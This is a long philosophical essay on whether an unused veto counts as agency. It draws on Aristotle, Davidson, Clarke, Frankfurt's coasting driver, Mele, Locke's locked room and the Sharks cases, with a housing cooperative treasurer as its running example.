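# Does an Unused Veto Count as Agency? Power Held, Power Exercised and the Choice Not to Act

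## Having a power and using it

A veto is a power to block something that another person or process has started, but not to start anything. Presidents and monarchs hold vetoes over laws, large shareholders sometimes hold them over mergers, and many clubs and committees have an officer who can block a decision by the other members. Many of these people rarely use the power, and some never do. The philosophy of action, which studies the difference between doing something and having it happen, covers the question of whether someone who leaves a veto unused is still acting, is only able to act, or is simply passive. The answer affects how much credit or blame a silent holder can take for what goes ahead.

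Suppose the treasurer of a housing cooperative can block any spending that its board approves if she files an objection within seven days. In her eleven years in the post, the board has approved about two hundred items and she has objected to none. Is she acting agentically?

### Three readings of the question

On one reading, the question is whether the treasurer has agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens by defining an agent as a being with the capacity to act. A capacity here is something an agent is able to do, whether or not she does it, so the treasurer qualifies even when she is asleep. On a narrower version of this reading, the question is whether she has the capacity to block spending. She does, as long as the cooperative's rules stand and her objections would reach the board in time.

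Someone else may take the question to be about exercise, meaning the use of a capacity on a particular occasion. Philosophers often reserve the word "agency" for this. People can reasonably disagree about whether the treasurer exercised any agency last March, when the board approved a new boiler and she let the week for a veto run out. Nothing visible happened, but she may have spent three evenings comparing boiler quotes.

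Psychologists also commonly use "agentic" to describe a person who shows initiative, starting a course of action without waiting for someone else to act first. The psychologist Albert Bandura uses the word in close to this sense in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, where he describes people as proactive contributors to their own circumstances. In this sense the treasurer is not agentic as treasurer, and she would not become so by objecting to everything, because she can use a veto only after someone else has acted.

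Someone who never takes the initiative can still exercise agency. A treasurer who objected every week would show no initiative in the sense just given, but nobody would doubt that she was acting. Taking the initiative and exercising agency are easy to confuse, partly because philosophers widely agree that agency involves initiation by the agent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. But they mean initiation in a weaker sense. If the treasurer files an objection, she initiates the filing, even though the board made the first move.

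### Aristotle on unused powers

The distinction between having a power and using it goes back to Aristotle, who developed it in the fourth century BC using knowledge as his example. In *On the Soul*, he describes three people who can each be called a "knower". The first has never studied grammar and is a knower only because humans are able to learn. The second has learned grammar and can bring it to mind at will, if nothing outside him prevents it. The third is using his knowledge to recognise a letter as an A, and only he is a knower in the full sense. According to the handbook chapter *Potentiality in Aristotle's Psychology and Ethics*, Aristotle's early work distinguished only between having knowledge and using it, and he added the potential to acquire it in *On the Soul*.

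The untaught person and the idle grammarian are both potential knowers, but they become actual knowers in different ways. The untaught person has to be changed by teaching, which repeatedly replaces ignorance with its opposite until he has the knowledge. The grammarian already has the knowledge and only starts to use it, and Aristotle doubts that this is an alteration. He thinks it absurd to say that a builder is altered when he builds a house.

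The cooperative has people at each of these stages. Any member could stand for treasurer. The present treasurer gained the power to object when she won the election, and filing an objection would only put that power to use. For eleven years she has held it without using it, like the grammarian when he is not thinking about grammar.

According to Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, the Megarians, a rival school of Greek philosophers, held that a thing can act only while it is acting, so a man who is not building cannot build. On this view, the treasurer would have had no veto on any day of her eleven years. Aristotle first replies that a builder acquires his art by learning it and loses it by forgetting, by accident or through the passage of time. If he also lost it whenever he put down his tools, Aristotle asks, how would he get it back the moment he picked them up again? Second, anyone who is not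 seeing at this instant would lack sight, so people would be blind many times a day, and deaf too. Finally, Aristotle argues that the Megarian view rules out all change, because if whatever is not happening cannot happen, a man who is sitting can never get up.

Aristotle replaces the Megarian rule with a test. A thing is capable of doing something if nothing impossible follows from supposing that it does it. The test is useful as a procedure but explains little as a definition, because "capable" and "impossible" are so closely related that someone puzzled about one will probably be puzzled about the other. To apply it to the treasurer, we suppose that she files an objection next Tuesday. If the members repealed the veto rule two years ago, or if the bank releases the money within the hour, her objection cannot block anything, and she has no veto power despite her title. Otherwise she has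 the power, even though she has not used it in eleven years.

The builder argument fits the treasurer less well than it first appears to, because Aristotle's builder has past houses as evidence of his skill, while she has never blocked anything. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarks that people have their senses before they use them but acquire arts and virtues by practising, as men become builders by building. A veto that comes with an office is like sight, since the rules grant it in full on the first day, but the judgement to use it well is more like building. So the treasurer could keep her formal power however long she left it unused, even if her skill at telling a bad contract from a good one had never developed or had faded.

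The *Ethics* also contains the remark closest to her case. Aristotle argues that virtue alone cannot be the highest good, since a person could apparently have it while asleep or through a lifetime of inactivity. He goes on to say that it makes no small difference whether one places the good in possession or in use, and that the crown at Olympia goes to people who compete, however strong or beautiful the others may be. That seems right for a runner, but it is less clear what a veto holder would have to do to compete, since there may be years in which the best possible treasurer would read every item and block none.

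Later in the same work, Aristotle says there is more than one way to have knowledge without using it. A man who is asleep, mad or drunk has his knowledge in one sense and lacks it in another. He may even recite scientific proofs or verses by the poet Empedocles, but Aristotle gives this no more weight than an actor's lines. A treasurer who reads the papers and lets the week pass without objecting leaves the veto unused, as does one who initials "no objection" on every sheet without looking, but the second is more like the drunk man reciting verses.

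### Why not-acting is awkward for the standard theory

Aristotle distinguishes having a power from using it, but this distinction doesn't settle how to classify someone who deliberately leaves a power unused. The modern theory of action also has difficulty accounting for this case, for a different reason.

That theory descends from Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is possibly the most widespread account of intentional action. It holds that an event is an intentional action when the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. In the early versions those states were a desire and a belief, but many later philosophers think that intentions have a role that desires and beliefs cannot fill. When the treasurer finally objects, for example, she wants the cooperative to keep its reserves and believes that an objection will stop the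 roof garden. She forms an intention to file one, and the intention causes her hand to sign. On Davidson's view, the same event can also be described in other ways, such as "annoying the chairman", and it is still her action even though she did not intend to annoy him.

The theory includes the words "in the right way" because of cases like Davidson's climber, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to get rid of the weight by loosening his grip. The intention unnerves him so badly that his hand loosens. His mental state caused the movement he intended, but he did not act. Defenders of the theory have found it hard to say what the right way is.

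When the treasurer let the boiler through, her intention caused no signature or movement of the hand. Clarke (2022), in *Negative Agency*, points out that a causal theorist seems driven to say that the intention caused an absence, which, if it is a thing at all, is very different from a bodily motion. An absence also appears to be a cause here, since the boiler went in partly because she did not object. Nor does it help to say, as some philosophers do, that the agent, rather than her mental states, causes her actions, because what she causes is still supposed to be an event or a state. Hornsby (1998), in *Action*, gives the example of Jane, who does not answer a question, and argues that there is no event that is her not answering it. *Omissions and Other Acts* (1985), a Princeton dissertation, had already argued for this reason that an approach built on events could not adequately account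 for human agency.

Michael Smith, who defends the standard theory, replies that if the theory counts any orientation of the body as a bodily movement, then keeping still is a movement too, and an intentional omission is just a bodily position with the right causes. Clarke accepts this for some cases. A mime holding a pose constantly makes small corrections to her muscles, so her refraining from moving plausibly is her act of holding still. But Clarke also describes a woman who decides not to take a chocolate while her arms hang at her sides. Gravity keeps her arms there. She could move them, so their position is under her control, but she is not controlling it, and she need not perform any action to leave the chocolate alone.

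The treasurer is much more like the chocolate case than the mime. In the seven days when she could have stopped the boiler, she slept, cooked and went to work, and it would be strange to pick out some posture from that week and call it her not objecting. The longer the silence, the stranger this would be. Clarke says that he has refrained from smoking for twenty years. He is never tempted now, so he has little need of his resolution, and he has none while he sleeps, but any credit he is due covers the whole period. He doubts that his twenty years of refraining is a thing, or a series of things, with a location.

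He concludes that the standard theory may be a good theory of action, but that it was a mistake to expect it to cover all of agency, because an agent can omit or refrain without any action that constitutes her doing so. A veto holder who performed no action may therefore still have exercised agency. This leaves open what else would have to be true of her to have done so.

### Refraining, omission and passivity

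A person refrains when they consider doing something and intentionally don't do it. The treasurer refrains when she reads the boiler contract, thinks about objecting, and lets it pass because the price is fair. The exact conditions for refraining are a further question, but a person must at least be able to do the thing, and their intention must bear on their not doing it.

Omission is a wider category. It includes intentionally not doing something and also failing to do what someone expected or required, which the agent may not be aware of. If the treasurer goes on holiday, forgets the file, and a contract with an obvious fraud in it goes through, she has omitted to object. Clarke calls such cases unwitting omissions. He thinks it is sufficient that the person ought to do the thing, has the ability and opportunity, believes that she can, does not do it, and is not aware of not doing it.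 His example is forgetting to buy milk on the way home. He also imagines a doctor who is dining out when she should be giving a patient a life-saving injection. If she had not been dining, she would have been dancing and the patient would still have died, so the death results from her failure to give the injection and does not depend on the dinner.

In *Omissions* (2014), according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Clarke holds that not acting generally counts as an omission only if some norm, standard or ideal calls for the act. It follows, a little oddly, that if the treasurer forgets the file and the contract happens to be sound, she has omitted to review it but has not omitted to object, because nothing called for an objection.

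An agent is passive when she does not act and no decision, attention or readiness on her part explains why. Suppose the treasurer is under anaesthetic for the whole week in which the board approves a routine repair to the gutters. No one expects her to block it, she does not consider it, and she could not respond if something went wrong. An outsider who read only the minutes could not tell this week from the week of the boiler.

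### The power to hold back

Psychologists have treated restraint more positively than many theories of action do. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) writes that moral agency has an inhibitive aspect, the power to refrain from behaving inhumanely, and a proactive aspect, the power to behave humanely, which includes opposing what one regards as unjust even at great personal sacrifice. A person who refrains is therefore using a power. This fits some philosophers' view that the ability to do something and the ability to refrain from it are a single two-way power.

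Bandura also argues that people hold back because they monitor what they do, judge it against their own standards, and expect to think worse of themselves if they fall short. This expectation stops them before they act. The account is theoretical, and its distinction between the two aspects is a definition, not an experimental finding. Still, it explains how not acting can be in good part a person's own doing.

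Bandura's two aspects of moral agency, inhibitive and proactive, do not correspond neatly to leaving a veto unused and using it. Inhibitive agency restrains one's own wrongdoing, whereas a treasurer who stays silent lets other people's plans go forward. If she would have objected only out of spite, her silence is inhibitive agency. If the plan cheats the poorer tenants, proactive agency would require her to object, and her silence shows a lack of it. A veto can therefore be proactive in Bandura's moral sense even though it responds to someone else's move and so shows no initiative.

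Self-monitoring only operates when something activates it, and people have common ways of preventing that. Bandura notes that authorities keep themselves intentionally uninformed by not looking for evidence of wrongdoing and not asking obvious questions. A veto holder who arranges never to see the papers has made a decision about the papers, but this leaves her unable to decide anything about the contracts.

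### Four questions for any veto holder

The cooperative's minutes record two hundred approvals and no objections. They would read the same whether the treasurer was careful, forgetful or unconscious, so telling these cases apart requires information that isn't in the minutes.

1. Does the holder have the power? Aristotle's test applies here: suppose that she used it, and see whether anything would prevent it from working. Her title does not settle the matter, and neither does her record of silence.

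2. Is she tracking what happens? The treasurer who reads the contracts is in a position to notice a bad one. The one who initials them unread is not, though her formal power is the same.

3. Did she settle on not using it, for reasons? She might do this case by case, or once, by adopting a policy such as objecting only to spending that would exhaust the reserves. Attention alone is not enough for a yes, since she could follow every contract closely and still never make up her mind before the week ran out.

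4. Does her holding it change the outcome? The board may drop expensive plans before the vote because it expects her to object. It might do so even if she had stopped reading the papers years ago, or if the members had repealed her veto and nobody on the board had noticed.

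## A driver who coasts downhill without steering

In 1978 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published *The Problem of Action*, a paper on the difference between what people do and what merely happens in their bodies. In one passage, a man's car coasts downhill, moved by gravity alone. He is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the brake, the accelerator or the wheel. Frankfurt holds that the car is still moving under the man's guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively (quoted in Di Nucci, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, 2013).

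The driver drove down the hill even though he did nothing to the car on the way, and it would be odd to say that the car took him down. If he was acting, perhaps the treasurer was also acting in the week she read the boiler contract and let it through.

### How guidance works

Frankfurt starts with purposive movement, which is a wider category than action. A movement is purposive when something would correct it if it went off course. The correction must also come from a mechanism independent of whatever caused the disturbance. If a gust of wind pushes a car towards the verge, that mechanism is the driver, who turns the wheel to bring the car back.

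The guidance must also be the agent's own. Aguilar points out in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* (2020) that Frankfurt saw explaining guided behaviour and explaining when the guidance belongs to the agent as separate tasks. When a person's pupils widen in fading light, the movement is purposive, but a local process in the body guides it rather than the person. Frankfurt thinks agents at many levels of sophistication guide their behaviour, from a spider spinning a web to a person casting a vote.

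The mechanism that would make corrections may never need to, because nothing may go wrong. A thermostat set to 18 degrees is still regulating a room that stays at 19 all night, although the heating never comes on. In the same way, the driver guides the car because of what he would do if it began to speed up or drift.

Di Nucci, who defends this account, argues that guidance can't be one more thing the driver does. If acting requires control, and control is itself an activity, the definition is circular. He therefore calls guidance a passive form of control, which a person can have over something without actively controlling it.

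*Agentially Controlled Action* states the account as a definition before rejecting it. A movement is an action under the agent's control if and only if she has the capacity to intervene, in a way that makes success more likely, whenever the movement's success would otherwise be in jeopardy. This is a capacity view because it requires her to be able to intervene but not to do so.

### Why the causes of a movement are not enough

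Frankfurt objected that the standard theory focuses on mental causes and so directs attention to the wrong time. Those causes may all be over before the movement starts, so the theory cannot require any relation between the agent and the movement while it is happening. Yet people acting are in touch with their movements throughout. They also usually know directly what they are doing, whereas on the causal theory, as Aguilar explains the objection, they would have to infer it from how the movement came about.

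An accident can also come between an intention and the movement it causes, as with Davidson's unnerved climber, or after the movement. Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains. In one well-known case of a later accident, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her to death. He intended his shot to kill her and it did, but he did not intentionally shoot her dead.

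Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, who defend a causal theory, reply that an intention contains a plan the agent has to follow, and the pigs were not in the plan. Di Nucci answers that we can construct a new accident for any plan. Suppose the man planned to hit her in the chest and did, but she was wearing a bulletproof vest and died because the impact knocked her onto a knife. We could say his plan excludes the vest and the knife, but someone could then invent another accident, and the plan would soon be more detailed than anything people have in mind when they act. Even a plan that comes true in every detail isn't enough. Di Nucci imagines a bullet that follows exactly the path the gunman intended, but only because an invisible superhero took hold of it halfway and steered it along that path.

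Markus Schlosser, another causal theorist, tries a different repair, arguing that nervousness is not about anything. So when the climber's intention works through nervousness, what he intended plays no part in explaining the movement. Di Nucci replies that it clearly does, since the climber became nervous because he intended to drop his companion. An intention to have a drink after the climb would not have made his hand shake.

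According to Di Nucci, the agents in these cases lack control. The climber could not have tightened his grip once he was trembling, and the gunman could not direct the pigs. Frankfurt's account explains both failures simply. But the examples suggest only that control is necessary for action. The coasting driver acts only if control is also sufficient, and Di Nucci concedes that a full theory of guidance would have to argue for this separately.

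Di Nucci also considers a version of the bullet story that is close to a veto. This time the shot is accurate, and the superhero could easily divert it but doesn't. He cautiously suggests that the shooter and the superhero may both have guidance over the killing, so that both kill her intentionally. The superhero is certainly to blame, but it seems more natural to blame him for letting her die than for killing her. If he killed her because he could have stopped the bullet, then by the same reasoning the treasurer bought the boiler and everything else the board has paid for in eleven years.

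### Does an intention keep the drive going?

Mele thinks a causal theory can cover the driver after all. His 1997 paper *Passive Action* begins with a student called Peter, who wakes face down on a sled speeding down a snowy hill. Members of a fraternity have put him there as part of his initiation. He could slide off or steer, but he decides to pretend to be asleep so that they will think the prank never troubled him. He is ready to take control if there is a log in the way, but there isn't one, and he lets the sled run. Peter is closer to a veto holder than Frankfurt's driver is, because other people started the ride and he can only choose whether to stop it or change its course.

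Frankfurt's driver, whom Mele calls Al, is satisfied with how the car is moving. Mele argues that Al could not be satisfied unless he had some desire or intention about its movement. It is then natural to say that Al is coasting because he wants to, or has decided to, and to take "because" causally. If he had not wanted to coast, he normally would not have. On this suggestion, a standing intention causally sustains the coasting throughout the drive. This also answers Frankfurt's complaint about timing, because the cause continues during the action.

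Zhu argues in *Passive action and causalism* (2004) that this defence fails. According to Di Nucci, Zhu objects that Mele has shown at most that Al has an intention, not that the intention is a cause, since some philosophers think that reasons can explain what a person does without causing it. Di Nucci adds that Al may not even intend to coast. Perhaps he only intends to get home, and leaves the car alone because coasting is taking him there. Al does not intend *not* to coast, but the absence of an intention is not a mental state and can't be the cause that Mele needs.

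Di Nucci also borrows an argument from Carolina Sartorio about a bystander who watches a child drown. Sartorio claims that the bystander fails to jump in because he never forms an intention to jump in, not because he forms one to stay out. If coasting is a similar omission, an intention to coast would not explain it even if Al had one.

These replies show that Al needs no specific intention to coast, but Mele is right that he needs some relevant aim in the background, even if gravity keeps the car moving. A driver who did not care where the car went would have nothing to be satisfied with, and nothing that happened to the car could count as going wrong, so he would have nothing to stand ready to correct. For the treasurer, a general aim of keeping the cooperative solvent would be enough. She would not need a separate intention to let each of the two hundred items through.

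### From correcting a movement to stopping it

Zhu follows Frankfurt and treats an action as a relation in which the agent guides and controls his bodily movements. In a passage quoted in *Agentially Controlled Action*, he proposes to explain this relation by underlying structures and their functions, without any special kind of causation by agents. Like Frankfurt's account, Zhu's is mainly about keeping a movement on course.

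Two other philosophers give more weight to the power to stop. Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), thinks of an agent as someone who settles what happens with her body. When she dances, she doesn't consciously supervise many of her exact movements, and some are not the ones she would have liked to make. They still count as her own because she keeps the capacity to "prevent altogether, stop in its tracks, reverse, alter" or otherwise affect them, and could have supervised them directly at any instant. Steward also connects agency with the power to refrain, which matters for doctors who withhold treatment.

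Levy, in *Intentional Action First* (2013), takes intentional action as basic and uses it to explain more casual things we do, such as walking absent-mindedly or brushing our teeth out of habit. He proposes that something is a person's action at a given time if and only if she has, at that time, the capacity and the opportunity to intentionally stop, and to intentionally continue, the bodily movements involved.

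Di Nucci's version is about which actions are intentional. He requires that the agent be able to intervene, and that she can reasonably be expected to know, or find out, what she is doing under the description in question. Suppose someone rings an unfamiliar number and reaches a friend, who got the number only yesterday. She did not ring her friend intentionally, though she would have if she had recognised the number, even with the same finger movements.

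Levy and Steward come very close to making a veto sufficient for action. On their views, a person who could stop a movement but lets it continue is performing it. But Levy requires the power to continue as well as to stop, and the treasurer can't go ahead with a purchase that the board has dropped. More importantly, both write about movements of the agent's own body. Frankfurt's car is outside the driver's body, but nobody else is driving it. When the treasurer lets the boiler purchase through, other people have chosen the boiler and will arrange the installation, and it is not obvious that her power to stop them makes any of this her action.

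### Breathing, swallowing and sitting upright

The main objection in *Agentially Controlled Action* is that people can interrupt many bodily movements that are not their actions. Someone absorbed in writing an email also breathes, blinks, swallows and holds herself upright. She could take over any of these movements at any moment, but they are not her actions in the sense that writing is. If the capacity to intervene were enough to make a movement an action, they would all be her actions.

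Breathing is the paper's main example. Sensors in the brainstem and in the aortic and carotid bodies, near major arteries, respond to changes in the blood, chiefly in carbon dioxide. The respiratory centre of the brainstem then adjusts the depth and rhythm of breathing by driving the diaphragm and the muscles of the ribs and abdomen. This control is flexible and goal-directed, but the person is not exercising it. She can also breathe actively, to calm herself before a speech or catch her breath after a run. Active breathing uses mostly the same muscles and can respond to the same signals, but it also involves the motor cortex, which is important in voluntary movement.

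Passive breathing meets each of the capacity theorists' conditions. Frankfurt requires that a person be ready to intervene when success is in jeopardy, and someone who gets too little oxygen feels short of breath and can breathe more deeply. Levy's condition holds because she can stop breathing for a while and start again. Di Nucci's extra condition doesn't exclude breathing either, because anyone can be expected to know that she is breathing. Yet Di Nucci and Levy treat such movements as things that merely happen.

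They could change their minds and call every breath an action, but this has strange results. People sometimes wake when they have trouble breathing and take control of their breath, so they would seem to be acting all night while asleep. A person who has nearly drowned may temporarily be unable to override her breathing, and we would have to say that a lifelong action had paused until she recovered.

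Di Nucci and Levy reply more convincingly that our control over these movements is too limited. We can put off a blink but can't avoid blinking for good, and a reflex eventually overrides anyone who holds her breath. *Agentially Controlled Action* responds that many ordinary actions have limits too. No one can keep an arm raised forever, but raising it is still an action. The paper also argues that swallowing and posture lack the limit that breathing has. People can hold back from swallowing unless something in the mouth triggers the reflex, and patients with a fear of swallowing avoid it for long periods. It is a guess that they could avoid it permanently, or that a determined person could control her posture forever. But the argument doesn't need either guess, because the raised arm already shows that an action need not be something we can control indefinitely.

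A capacity theorist might say instead that active and passive breathing are different movements, so a deliberate breath replaces the passive one rather than intervening in it. But the two may share a goal, a source of information and a set of muscles. The clear difference is in their causes, and capacity theorists set out to explain action without relying on causes.

Someone might also require the agent to be aware that she can intervene. The paper argues that if she must have this in mind at the time, the requirement wrongly excludes actions like changing gear, since a driver seldom thinks about what she could do if the change went wrong. If the awareness only has to come when she needs it, the requirement fails to exclude breathing, because people have that sort of awareness of it all day.

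Capacity theorists could weaken the objection by adding a condition that nothing else is already in control. Gravity pulls Frankfurt's car downhill, but only the driver would correct its course, whereas the brainstem is already regulating each breath before the person intervenes. But this condition would also exclude many real actions. Steward accepts that subsystems of the body carry out much of our movement, and a person is still dancing even though her spinal cord helps control her steps. The comparison is still useful for vetoes. A board with a budget and competing quotes is already controlling its own spending, so a treasurer who could override it is more like someone who could hold her breath than like the driver of the coasting car.

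### Attention as something the driver does

*Agentially Controlled Action* prefers a causal control view, on which a movement is a person's action only if she actually influences it as it unfolds. Unlike the standard theory, this view considers the causes that operate throughout a movement, not just those that start it. It seems to imply, wrongly, that coasting is not the driver's action, because he does nothing to the car. The paper replies that he does much more than he appears to, and draws on three writers to explain why.

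Wayne Wu starts from the fact that there are usually many ways to act. A person reaching for a glass can use either hand and several grips, so some selection has to happen before she can act. Wu holds that attention does the selecting, and that an intention works by steering attention while the movement continues. In *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, a post about his book, he writes that attention is present in all action as guidance.

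Denis Buehler makes a narrower claim. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, he compares a macaque searching bushes for raspberries with the same macaque when a bright object suddenly appears at the edge of its view. During the search the macaque directs its attention from place to place, but the bright object captures its attention, and that shift is passive. He argues that in primates the executive system, which switches between tasks, keeps relevant information in memory and suppresses distractions, produces the guided shifts. Buehler credits this system's work to the whole animal because, unlike the system that controls breathing, it coordinates many other systems. *Explicating agency* argues that the executive system constitutes the human capacity to guide visual attention, but Buehler does not claim to have shown that every action involves it.

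According to *Agentially Controlled Action*, Chandra Sripada thinks that agents keep choosing between options before and during an action, in decisions that take a few hundred milliseconds. He also thinks that ignoring a distraction, or leaving a tasty treat alone, takes a series of small mental actions. This complicates Clarke's example of the woman who decides not to take a chocolate. If she is tempted, she may be doing a good deal mentally while her arms hang at her sides. If she has lost interest, Clarke's description seems right and she need not do anything more.

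This means the coasting driver is watching the road, predicting where the car will go and repeatedly deciding to leave it alone. The climber, by contrast, has lost the ability to decide what his hand does. Someone breathing passively is not making decisions about her breath. The paper claims that paying attention to one's breathing makes it active. This is mainly a report of what it feels like. If it is true, breathing can't show us what happens when someone attends to a process and leaves it alone, which is the case that matters for a veto.

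Henry, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, challenges Wu's view by asking whether attending is itself an action. If it is, and every action requires attention, it requires a further act of attending, and so on without end. If it is only a reflex, the agent seems to have no role. Henry accepts that Wu can avoid the dilemma, but thinks the resulting view has trouble explaining how attending could ever be an action.

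The coasting car raises a simpler difficulty. The driver's attention changes what he knows and decides but not the car's speed or direction, so a strict causal control view would have to say that he is not acting. The paper counts his continued attention and decisions as small exercises of causal control, which is reasonable, since a different decision would have changed the car's path. But this reasoning depends on what would have happened if he had decided to brake, which sounds a lot like Frankfurt's view. The two views still disagree about whether the driver must actually be watching or only be able to watch.

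### Two drivers on the same hill

Suppose Ruth and Sam coast down the same hill in identical cars, at the same speed and along the same line. Neither touches the controls, and both arrive safely. Ruth watches the road the whole way. Sam's eyes are open, but he is going over an argument he had at work and takes nothing in.

On the causal control view, Ruth is acting and Sam is not. *Agentially Controlled Action* says that a driver is not acting when her thoughts wander to a heated argument at work or when she closes her eyes. Steward's condition seems to count both Ruth and Sam as acting, since Sam could have brought the car under his supervision at any moment. Levy's probably does too, if we extend it from bodies to cars. Sam's foot and brakes work, and the only thing stopping him from using them is that it doesn't occur to him.

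Frankfurt's own wording is harder to apply, because it requires Sam to be both in a position to intervene and prepared to do so. He may be in a position to intervene, but it is doubtful that he is prepared to, because he is ready only for dangers that would catch his attention. He would probably look up and brake if a lorry sounded its horn, but he might not notice the car drifting quietly towards the verge until it was too late.

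*The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023) describes two examples from Mele that together challenge both parts of Frankfurt's condition. In the first, Al is willing to intervene, but a mind-reading demon would paralyse him if he decided to. The demon is modelled on the unused intervener in Frankfurt's earlier paper (1969). Mele concludes that Al is coasting purposively even though he is in no position to intervene. In the second, Al is reckless and has decided to keep coasting no matter what. He isn't prepared to intervene, but Mele thinks his coasting is still purposive.

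Carter offers a way to save Frankfurt's verdicts about action, though Frankfurt could not accept all of it. Following Steward and Maria Alvarez, Carter rejects cases like the demon outright. For the reckless driver, he reads "prepared" as simply "able". Al would brake if he saw his family standing across the road, despite his earlier decision, so in this sense he was prepared all along. But Sam is also able to brake, so if being prepared requires only ability, Frankfurt's condition does not distinguish Sam from Ruth. Carter leaves open whether his reading or Mele's gives the better account of passive action.

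It seems better to keep the stricter sense of "prepared" and accept that it depends on something going on in the driver. Ruth can respond to a drift towards the verge because she is watching. Frankfurt is right that she need not touch the wheel, and the causal control view is right that a working wheel and a licensed driver are not enough. The reckless driver then needs separate treatment. If he is watching the road and has chosen not to brake, his coasting may still reflect a decision, but he is no longer guarding against anything.

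Sam can still be acting when his mind wanders. Experienced drivers think about other things for much of a journey, and Levy's absent-minded toothbrusher is surely brushing his teeth. A causal control theorist can say that such people still give the task a little attention without noticing or remembering it. That is plausible for a driver who keeps making slight corrections to the wheel. It is harder to establish for someone coasting with his hands in his lap, because nothing he does shows whether he is monitoring the road. To find out, an experimenter would have to create a problem and see how quickly he responded, as researchers do when they measure lapses of attention in people supervising a machine.

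The treasurer who reads each contract is like Ruth, and the one who initials them unread is like Sam, except that the treasurer doesn't have to watch continuously. A car can go wrong at any second, but a contract usually stays the same for the seven days in which she can object to it. Once she has read it carefully and decided that it is sound, she can ignore it until the deadline without becoming like Sam, unless something changes, such as the supplier going bankrupt.

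## A person who decides to stay put

A driver who coasts downhill with his eyes on the road and a working brake has decided not to stop and is also able to stop. But a person can decide not to do something without being able to do it. The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic example in *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, first published in 1689. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person the man longs to see and talk to, then locks them in. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. He does not know that he could not leave.

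Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man's stay is voluntary, because he prefers it to leaving. But he is not free to leave. Locke defines freedom as the power to do a thing or not do it, whichever the mind prefers, and this man would still be in the room if he preferred to leave. Locke concludes that the opposite of "voluntary" is "involuntary", not "necessary", so a person can willingly do what he could not have avoided.

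Locke also holds that a paralysed man who would rather sit still than move sits still voluntarily. This is harder to accept, and Locke himself gives a reason to doubt it a few paragraphs later. He admits that "preferring" is not quite the right word for willing, since a man may prefer flying to walking but never wills to fly. In willing, he says, the mind knowingly exerts the control it "takes itself to have" over the person. The man in the room believes he can leave, so he can will to stay. The paralysed man presumably knows he can't move, so he may be content to sit still without having chosen to. If so, deciding not to act requires believing that one could act, though that belief may be false.

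Suppose the members of the housing cooperative repealed the treasurer's veto last month, but the letter telling her was lost in the post. She reads the boiler contract, thinks it over and decides not to veto it. She has made up her mind as fully as she would have before the repeal, but she couldn't have blocked the contract.

### A rescue that would have failed

Nobody would blame Locke's man for staying. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's "Sharks" case has a similar structure, but the man in it behaves badly. *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* (Clarke 2011) discusses the case at length. John sees from the beach that a child in the sea is in trouble. He expects the child to drown without his help, but he decides that a rescue isn't worth the effort and stands by while the child drowns. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child.

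Fischer and Ravizza hold that John is not responsible for not saving the child, and Clarke agrees. John may still be responsible for deciding not to bother and for not trying.

A variant by Frankfurt, which Clarke calls "Sloth", suggests that people can be responsible for omitting what they could not have done. There are no sharks this time, but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would have prevented him from deciding on a rescue if he had seriously considered one. John never does, so the monitor leaves him alone. Because of the monitor, John could not have saved the child, yet all three philosophers judge that he can be responsible for not doing so.

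To explain the difference, Clarke asks what would have happened if John had intended to save the child. In "Sloth" he would have been able to do it, and in "Sharks" he would not. Clarke proposes that a person is responsible for omitting something only if she would have been able to do it had she intended to. He makes an exception for people who are responsible for their own inability, such as a man who released the sharks himself the day before so that nobody could rescue a drowning child.

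Clarke also applies the proposal to two versions of Locke's room. In one, the door is unlocked but will quickly lock if the man tries to leave. In the other, it is locked but will quickly unlock if he tries. Clarke holds the man responsible for not leaving only in the second version, because his responsibility depends on whether he would find the door unlocked if he went to it, not on whether it is locked while he sits talking.

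Fischer and Ravizza disagree with Clarke about a case in which a bad man keeps the sharks in a pen and would release them if John went into the water. They count John as responsible because they hold fixed that the gate stays shut. Clarke replies that John would clearly not be responsible if an excited shark would have rammed the gate open, and that it can't matter whether a man or a shark opens it.

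Veto holders can be in this position without knowing it. Suppose the chairman of the cooperative had privately resolved to pay the boiler supplier in full as soon as anyone objected. By Fischer and Ravizza's reasoning, the treasurer could be responsible for not blocking the purchase, while Clarke's reasoning implies that she is not. Clarke's answer seems better, since the treasurer's veto could not have stopped the purchase.

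### Does refraining require the ability to act?

Whether John is responsible for not saving the child is a separate question from whether he refrained from saving the child. Zimmerman (1981), in *Taking Some of the Mystery out of Omissions*, argues that people can omit only what they are able to do. In his example, Smith sees a car accident from the rocking chair on his porch, considers helping, and decides not to bother. Smith intentionally omits to help the victims. Zimmerman holds that if someone had secretly fastened Smith to the chair, Smith would omit to try to help but would not omit to help.

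For Zimmerman, ability separates omissions from the things a person merely doesn't do. Bacchini (2018), in *Reconciling omissions and causalism*, notes that without a limit like this, his own theory would imply that a man jogging in the park is omitting to fly to the constellation of Lyra. Philosophers who treat acting and refraining as uses of one two-way power have another reason to agree with Zimmerman, since on their view nobody has the power to refrain without the power to act.

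Elazar Weinryb, whose view Zimmerman reports, requires only that the person believe she can do the thing. A good argument for this is that Smith sees the same accident, goes through the same deliberation, and stays put for the same selfish reason whether or not he is strapped down. He would discover the strap only if he tried to get up, and he has decided not to. It would be odd if a strap he never feels determined whether he refrained. Locke's verdict that the man in the room stays voluntarily also supports this view.

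Zimmerman objects that Weinryb's definition of refraining is too broad. Roughly, it requires a person to want not to do something, to believe that she can do it, and not to do it. A dinner guest who wants not to offend his host could meet all three conditions while convinced that he has just offended him. He has not refrained from giving offence, because he thinks he has given it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect Weinryb's claim about ability. Weinryb could add that the person must know she is not doing the thing, and the fastened Smith would still count as refraining.

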